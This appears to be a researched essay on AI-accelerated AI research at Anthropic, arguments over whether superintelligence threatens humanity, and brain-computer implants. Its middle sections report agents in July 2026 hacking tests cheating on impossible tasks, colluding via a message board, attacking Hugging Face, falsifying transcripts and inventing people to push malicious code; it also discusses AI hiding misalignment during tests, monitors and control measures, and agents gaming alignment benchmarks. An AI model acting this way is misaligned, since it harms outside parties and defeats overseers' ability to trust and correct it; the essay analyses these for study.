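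Anthropic's staff reported far higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these figures, which come from informal polls on the company's Slack, very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and gains for individual employees don't show how much the company as a whole gained. METR's earlier trial is another reason for doubt, because developers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

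METR had already objected to this kind of evidence in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was low. METR said that the report's staff survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

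### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined records of computing power, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

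The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's best score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's interpretation that the company made as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

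The estimate depends considerably on the method, and Anthropic's own estimates were mostly lower.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, document accompanying Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
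| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to METR's inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released, the last of which finished training in September or October. Outsiders who looked only at released models would have seen less of the acceleration. Zvi thinks they could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not lastingly changed.

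METR's result seems to contradict Anthropic's public statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

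METR and Anthropic had similar numbers but described them differently. METR complained that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

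Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason to look fast, but this cannot easily explain the result, since its public estimates were lower than METR's.

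### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that computing power for training did not start growing faster, so this cannot explain the acceleration. It is much less sure what caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without that help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in the acceleration of late 2025.

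The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The best scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough. The scores of Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, and then by about the same amount. Each company has thus had one acceleration, and Anthropic's may simply be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which reached its models a year later.

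This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration then raises the rate for the period before October 2025. METR's own explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's finding on computing power weakens nostalgebraist's explanation if Anthropic had to spend much more on training to catch up, but not if it mostly found a better method.

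A new training method raises the pace once, after which it stays roughly level, while help from AI should raise it again with each better model. METR notes that some growth rates have recently risen further, which is some evidence that help from AI is the cause, but the public cannot examine most of the underlying data.

The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks, because the index relies on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR says it may overstate improvement on less clearly defined work. But METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

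### When the loop would sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research may be too weak to keep progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, treats this as a question about elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the share of an improvement that comes back as further improvement.

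Suppose that making models 10% better speeds up research by 8%, and that this makes the next models 4% better than they would otherwise have been. The elasticities are 0.8 and 0.5, and their product is 0.4. The extra 4% then produces another 1.6%, and so on, for a total gain of 10%/(1 − 0.4), or about 17%. The loop amplifies the first improvement, but each further gain is smaller than the last. If the product were 1 or more, the gains would not shrink.

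Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. METR's later findings on Anthropic are compatible with this, because a weak loop can still double the pace if AI's help has grown enough. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become excellent at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without improving much at other economically valuable work, and the loop would then produce less than its speed suggested.

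METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the objection that a shortage of experiments will soon halt an explosion in software. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and says it is not confident in its current view, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

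Some people who build these systems think the loop could become much stronger within two years. In September more than 20 researchers published a paper on the pace of AI progress. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Exame, a Brazilian magazine, they write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The researchers' standing is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but the extrapolations are still uncertain.

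Fast progress alone would not show that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the balance between the help that better AI gives to research and the growing difficulty of further progress. In this model, more productive researchers can speed everything up without changing the balance, and the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies learn from one another, the loop may become self-amplifying across the industry even though it has not done so within any single company. Giving rivals a road map, which worries McCandlish, could therefore help the industry reach that point as well as have commercial consequences.

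A company could measure the strength of its own loop more directly by randomly assigning last year's model to some research teams and this year's to others, then comparing what they achieve. It would then have to find out how much any extra progress improves the next model. In METR's trial, experienced developers were reluctant to work without AI, so researchers might object to using the older model.

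Progress will probably accelerate for a while as AI takes over more of the research, whether or not the process becomes self-sustaining, and that acceleration could end once little is left to take over. The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be continued acceleration after that point. Over several generations, with staff and computing power growing no faster than before, each model would bring the same improvement in less time than the last, perhaps six months, then five, then four. The models would have to get better at choosing what to research, as well as at tasks that a computer can check.

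## Whether superintelligence would threaten humanity

Even if AI research became self-sustaining and led to superintelligence, the resulting system might do exactly what people wanted. Anyone who expects a catastrophe therefore also needs to explain what goals the system would have and why people couldn't stop it from pursuing them.

### The argument in four steps

Most versions of the argument have the same four steps:

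1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
2. Whatever its final goal, a system can usually achieve more of it by gaining resources, staying in operation and keeping the goal unchanged.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
4. People could not correct or stop a system far more capable than they are.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would probably pursue a goal that nobody chose for it, and would harm people, even if it didn't hate them, because they were in its way or had something it could use.

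In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom called the first step the orthogonality thesis and the second the instrumental convergence thesis. In his 2014 book, he used them to outline an argument that the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence is an existential catastrophe, though he presented most of this as speculation.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more certain. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best players. A Lawfare review calls their thesis unproven because they do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed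 in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be highly intelligent in this sense even if its only goal were to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system that plans superbly might lack the faculty needed to understand them, and so might not recognize that its goal was pointless or wrong.

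The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes this point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), and thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things a mind could want. The thesis therefore takes away the hope that intelligence automatically brings good values, but does not show that a superintelligence would have bad ones.

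### Whether most goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the best-known early case for the second step. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification, avoid harm to themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers prevented it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), on his website, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power and money for books and tutors would help it do that, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

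Gallow objects that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. If a system's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it has no reason to build an empire first.

He tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligence that assigns a random value to every possible outcome, and asked whether it would favour some choices over others. He found that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its options open and preserving its own desires.

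Suppose the system can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others. If each of the five is equally likely to be the one it values most, it takes today's prize with a probability of 1/5 and waits with a probability of 4/5. The bias towards preserving desires works similarly. Suppose the system can choose between *a* and *b* if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose *a* if it changes them. Only one of the three possible outcomes involves a change of desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most, the system keeps its desires with a probability of 2/3.

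Keeping options open can mean risking death, however. If a safe choice ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, a system with random desires will usually play roulette. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. He calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false" and thinks that what remains of it supports Bostrom's conclusion only weakly. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper, argues that rationality does not even require a system to preserve its goals. On this view, it is irrational for an agent to neglect a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal is not neglecting it, because it no longer has that goal.

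Gallow's result is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence would cause catastrophe whatever it wanted. It is less reassuring about the systems that companies are likely to build, because nobody gives an AI random desires. Companies train AI to complete long, difficult tasks, and money, computing power and access are useful for those tasks much more often than for random desires. Companies could also train AI to respect limits. The second step therefore depends on what training produces, and Gallow concludes that researchers need to study which desires future systems are likely to have.

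### What training produces

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Developers adjust a language model's billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, but they don't write its goals into it, and many different sets of goals could produce the same behaviour in training. Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, and a taste for sugar helped them survive, but their descendants use contraception and buy calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, an AI trained to help people might want something that coincided with helping them only during training. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts AIs that "will not hate us" but will have "weird, strange, alien preferences".

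Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on analogies and parables where readers would expect evidence. They have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, but their complaint is fair. Evolution, for example, is an imperfect analogy for AI training because developers can test a model, find a bad tendency and retrain it, while nobody supervised evolution.

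Testing is less informative if an AI system can detect it. A system with goals its developers did not intend, and able to predict that they would retrain it if they found out, would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer do so. Such a system would therefore be likely to behave well in tests, as an aligned one would. Good behaviour in tests is still evidence of alignment, since many badly trained systems would not behave well, but this evidence gets weaker as systems get better at recognising tests.

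### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the fourth step. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that people and organisations will mainly stay in control even when AI is far more advanced. The argument splits intelligence into capability and power, a distinction quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Power is the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, humans gained power through technology rather than larger brains, and AI is one more technology that adds to it. An AI system's power depends on what people allow it to do.

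"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes limiting AI's power with ordinary engineering. It lists audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. The essay also argues that a system must prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. By this reasoning, an AI that would respond to an order for paperclips by turning the planet into them would fail at minor jobs long before it ran a factory.

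This argument answers the concern about a system that misunderstands its orders, but not the concern about one that understands them and has other aims. The distinction between capability and power is also weaker than it looks, because an AI agent can use technology too. It can write software, operate machines over the internet and pay people to do what it can't.

People may also hand over power voluntarily. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI "oracles". An executive could still overrule the oracle, but her control would be mostly formal if companies that did so kept losing to those that did not.

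Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with chess has its own weakness, because chess players start with equal forces, whereas in a conflict with AI, people would start out controlling the power stations, the factories and the armies. An AI's greater intelligence might outweigh that advantage, but the comparison doesn't show how much more intelligent the AI would need to be.

The danger depends largely on whether people can learn from small failures. Engineers made aircraft safe by investigating crashes, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI safety to improve gradually in the same way. Recursive self-improvement could leave too little time for this, because safeguards that worked on one generation of AI might have to work on a much more capable one a few months later.

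### Whether AIs would check one another

Other AIs might stop any AI that tried to take over. LeCun, for instance, has suggested that large, well-funded groups could build AI systems that specialise in taking down rogue ones. The defenders would need to be about as capable as the attacker, and they would not be if one company's AI improved explosively while its rivals' systems did not.

It also requires them to keep siding with humans. Bostrom points out that software agents might be able to show one another their goals and even change them, which would let them make binding deals. People could not offer such guarantees, so competing superintelligences might find it easier to bargain with one another than with humans.

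The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can prevent such collusion by using AI systems that differ in design, training and information, and by rewarding them for exposing one another's errors. A conspiracy among these systems would be hard to start and harder to keep secret. This seems right, but the protection depends on the differences between systems, so thousands of copies of one model working on similar tasks would not provide it.

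### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why anyone would build a superintelligence that pursued goals. His example of an alternative was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, while the user does the driving. He distinguished an agent, which works out which action would best achieve an aim and carries it out, from a tool, which does the same calculation but only explains the result.

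Yudkowsky replied that a plan for something more ambitious than a drive might have far more consequences than anyone could read through. The tool would have to select the ones that mattered, which would require a good understanding of what people value. Karnofsky's proposal still removes one danger, since a tool that stops after giving advice has no use for more resources. But users who cannot judge the advice are protected only as long as it is good.

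The writer Gwern Branwen objected in 2016 that tools would lose to agents. An agent does not have to wait for a person to approve each move, which is decisive in high-speed trading, for example. It can also learn better because it chooses what data to collect, what experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on. A company that insisted on tools would therefore fall behind one that used agents.

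Drexler hoped to get the benefits of agents without building one powerful agent. He expected general intelligence to take the form of many AI services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. Some would develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any system rewriting itself. Much of today's AI looks like this. But customers want somebody to coordinate the services, and if Gwern is right, they will eventually give that job to an agent too.

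So far companies have behaved as Gwern predicted and built agents as fast as they could. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* nevertheless argues that language models are "prediction without steering", and that the parts of an agent that set goals and plan are conventional software that people can understand. That describes early agents fairly well, but in recent ones the model does most of the planning in its own written reasoning, and developers have trained it by trial and error to finish tasks.

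Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the tool idea in 2025 under the name "Scientist AI". Their system would learn to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories about the data, another would use them to answer questions, and both would give their results with estimates of uncertainty. Researchers could use the system to study diseases. It could also monitor AI agents by estimating the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high.

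Companies or governments could require Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, so it would not have to beat agents in the market. But it would have to predict harm about as well as the agent could plan it. Anyone could also turn a sufficiently good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve some aim and then carrying out the answer.

### The incidents of July 2026

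Until recently, people relied almost entirely on thought experiments to argue about whether superintelligence would threaten humanity. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real targets on their own initiative during two tests of their hacking skills.

OpenAI ran the first test, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one of them set up a message board that others soon found. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

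Hundreds of agents attacked a company even though they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. According to METR, they did so mainly to understand the test's automatic scorer, because they thought it would also check how they had obtained those answers. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented such a check, so the simple cheat would have worked without the attack.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. One agent became an organiser, and nine of 30 agents that METR chose at random had received assignments that originated with it. Agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". At least one agent refused to join in, and a copy of the investigation on the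 forum LessWrong quotes its reasoning that the attack was malicious.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

The second test took place at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

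In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found that no harm resulted, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access, as was common in such tests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. AISI does not know to what extent the agents realised that their targets were real.

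### Two readings of the same events

The agents' behaviour fits several steps of the argument for fearing superintelligence. Nobody gave them the aim of stealing credentials, inventing identities or tampering with records. They adopted these aims because they seemed useful for other goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. Training had produced agents that pursued success at the expense of the limits their developers had in mind. Copies that were supposed to be isolated cooperated, which casts doubt on relying on AIs to police one another.

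The agents that risked failure to help the rest fit the theory less well, since they did not try to protect their own chances of success. Bostrom had allowed for something similar, writing that software that can copy itself need not care whether a particular copy survives, as long as its goal does. But some of these agents had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances.

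Someone who holds the tool view will see these incidents as badly run tests. OpenAI set impossible tasks and gave supposedly isolated agents a way to communicate. AISI gave systems skilled at hacking access to the internet without monitoring them live, and did not tell them to leave real people alone. These mistakes all have ordinary remedies, several of which are on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, and AISI has begun to introduce tighter network controls and live monitoring. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its security team noticing the problem. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026), calls the conduct "genie behavior", a term that suggests a system carrying out a request too literally more than one pursuing its own ambitions.

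The tool view is probably right about the immediate causes. Both investigations attribute the agents' conduct mainly to the tasks they were trying to complete, and neither identifies a hidden long-term aim. But the incidents suggest that good conduct in ordinary work is not enough to show that a system is safe. AISI had thought it unnecessary to forbid attacks on outsiders because the models had already had alignment training.

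It is also hard to say how common such behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the behaviour has happened more than once, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many times people ran such agents. Impossible tasks in hacking tests are also unusually likely to provoke cheating.

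These incidents don't show what a superintelligence would do. A more capable system might better understand and respect what people want, or it might break the same rules without getting caught. Investigators can count only the cases they find, so a fall in reported incidents could have either cause. The incidents do support the claim that misaligned behaviour can arise without anyone asking for it. But people were able to stop them, so they provide very little evidence about whether people could still correct a system much more intelligent than humans.

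### Repairing known failures

If developers can train bad tendencies out of a model, the third step of the argument becomes less worrying. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI could do this work. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems in small language models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and invented facts. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the results and tried again.

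They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a benchmark:

closed fraction = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

If a method raises a model's honesty score from 0.4 to 0.7, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. For each problem, Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

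The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in test conversations of one to five turns. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so judging a model's alignment by a single score is risky.

On the seven problems for which experienced safety researchers had suggested methods, the agents beat the best human method after a little over six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because they could learn from each attempt, and Chen and colleagues took the best of about 150 methods. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, so companies could use many of them.

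The most relevant experiment for superintelligence was a small one in which a weaker model trained a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% in an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. If each generation of AI could align the next this way, safety work might keep pace with an intelligence explosion.

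Several of the researchers were at Anthropic, which would benefit if this worked, but they acknowledge its limits. They chose problems that people already knew how to measure, and did not check whether the improvements would survive further heavy training on other tasks. The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a more determined system might.

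In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that automated alignment research could fail even if the AIs doing it are honest. Some alignment questions have no benchmark, and people find the answers hard to judge. An AI might therefore produce a convincing safety case containing a mistake that neither it nor its supervisors noticed, and developers would release a misaligned system, confident that they had aligned it.

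Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI will have, using earlier generations as examples. This could work well while each generation resembles the last. It would be least reliable in an intelligence explosion, when the next system might differ from all the earlier ones and developers would have the least time to find out how.

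## Brain implants, nanorobots and the prospect of merging

If people can't be sure of controlling a superintelligence, they might try to become part of one. Kurzweil expects them to, but he welcomes the prospect and does not see it as a defence. Doctors and engineers have begun testing a few steps in his forecast on people, but others are still only ideas.

### Kurzweil's path

The Romanian news agency Mediafax describes most of the path that Kurzweil lays out in his 2024 book and in interviews:

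1. Around 2030, AI speeds up medicine so much that the most careful people stop losing life expectancy as they age.
2. At about the same time, software trained on someone's messages, photographs and videos becomes a realistic digital copy of that person, which Kurzweil calls "You 2".
3. In the 2030s, brain-computer interfaces make artificial components part of how people decide. Nanorobots, machines far too small to see, then enter the brain through its capillaries and link the cortex to computers in the cloud.
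4. By 2045, people are a million times more intelligent, and most of each mind is no longer biological.

The merger depends mainly on the third step. Longer lives matter to it only because they would let people who are now middle-aged take part. Copying a person in software does not require a merger.

The fourth step would also have to happen very quickly. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, so if nanorobots began linking brains to the cloud in 2035, intelligence would have to double every six months to get there by 2045. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every 16 months since 2005. Kurzweil's price curve alone is therefore not enough, though better software and more spending could make up the difference.

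### Living long enough

Kurzweil calls the goal of the first step "longevity escape velocity". Suppose medical progress adds *m* years to a person's remaining life expectancy each calendar year. She uses up one year by living it, so her remaining life expectancy changes by *m* − 1 years each year. If *m* is 0.25 and she has 20 years left, she runs out after 20/0.75, or about 27 years. If *m* reaches 1 and stays there, her remaining life expectancy stops falling, though she can still die in an accident.

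At present *m* is a few months, according to *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026). Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach escape velocity by around 2030, and in 2026 interviews he said 2032. He thinks AI will design the drugs and biological simulators will test them in hours, instead of the years that clinical trials take.

The simulators are the weak point. To replace a trial of an anti-ageing drug, a simulator would have to predict the drug's effects on the human body over decades, and researchers could confirm those predictions only by waiting for people to age. Human trials of a new drug typically take about six to eight years, so even a drug that entered trials in 2026 would probably not reach patients before 2032.

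The best evidence that ageing can be slowed in people is modest. In the CALERIE trial, researchers asked healthy adults to eat 25% less for two years, and they managed about half that reduction. In 2023, Daniel Belsky's team at Columbia University found that the participants had aged 2 to 3% more slowly than the comparison group on one measure based on chemical marks on DNA. Two other DNA measures showed no effect. No trial has yet shown that a treatment makes people live longer by slowing ageing.

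The gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky considers a dramatic extension of life implausible this century. Hopewell notes that even optimists give later dates than Kurzweil. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, puts the odds at about even by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. Kurzweil's correct predictions have mostly been about computing, and his dates for medicine have tended to be too early.

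### How an implant reads speech

The step from medicine to machines in the brain has better evidence, nearly all from people who have lost the ability to move or speak. In July 2023, surgeons in California operated on a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the five-hour operation. The surgeons made a 5-by-5-centimetre opening in his skull and pushed four small grids of electrodes 1.5 millimetres into the area of the cortex that directs the muscles of speech.

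Each grid has 64 electrodes, and each electrode picks up the electrical activity of one neuron or a few. When the man tries to speak, the system turns this activity into text in three stages:

1. For each of the 256 electrodes, a computer counts the sharp voltage spikes that neurons produce when they fire, and measures the strength of the signal. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
2. A neural network, trained on sentences that he attempted on request, converts the numbers into probabilities for the 39 basic sounds of American English and for silence. It does this every 80 milliseconds.
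3. Language models find the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and then the most likely sentence.

A speech synthesiser trained on recordings from before his illness can then read the sentence aloud in something like his old voice. The first time the words he was trying to say appeared on the screen, he cried with joy, and the researchers stopped the test so that he and his family could celebrate.

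The implant records the commands the brain sends to the mouth and throat, so it reads attempted movement more than thought in general. The language models turn this unclear signal into fluent English, which hides some of the uncertainty. For example, the system produced the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which the man rated only "mostly correct".

### Speed and accuracy

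Two trials published in 2023 had reached higher speeds but made far more mistakes, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026). Each row of the table describes one person, and the error rate is the share of words the system got wrong.

| System | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
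| Electrodes on the brain's surface, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Same man in later tests, speaking aloud | 125,000 | 30.6 | Under 1% |
| Same man in later tests, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the later tests. The same man used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, mostly with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. Before the operation, he typed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse.

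The participant reached the accuracy of over 99% while repeating sentences from a screen, at a speed below 56 words a minute. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as entirely correct before any editing. Sentences averaged about 10.7 words, so if mistakes fell on words at random, roughly 94% of words were right, because 0.94^10.7 ≈ 0.52. This estimate is rough, and he used older versions of the software for much of the period, but Card and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy was lower in conversation.

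After more than 19 months, over 90% of the electrodes in each grid could still detect neurons firing. But this result comes from one man. Wires ran through his skin to a cart of computers, and someone had to spend about 20 minutes connecting him each day. He couldn't use the system outside his home.

Neuralink's result looks like the best combination of speed and accuracy, but it comes from the company's own preliminary report on one participant. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) points out that academic groups, by contrast, publish peer-reviewed papers.

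### Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics

Companies are trying to make brain implants that work without wires or a cart of equipment. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, makes a wireless implant and uses a robot to insert its flexible electrode threads into the cortex. Its trials had 21 participants by January 2026 and were open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that each stand for a letter. No regulator has approved the device for sale.

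In early 2024, several threads came out of the brain of Neuralink's first participant within weeks of surgery, and he lost some control of his cursor. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reports that the company restored his performance by changing the software. Neuralink says that after it made changes to prevent this, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that its device has caused no serious adverse events. Its speech trial, VOICE, is an early feasibility study that FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists as running until October 2028.

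Synchron's implant, a mesh tube with electrodes, does not require open brain surgery. Doctors pass it up through the jugular vein until it rests in a blood vessel over the motor cortex. In a study of six people, putting it in place took a median of 20 minutes, and no one had a device-related serious adverse event in the brain or blood vessels over the following year, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. Participants used the implant to point and click.

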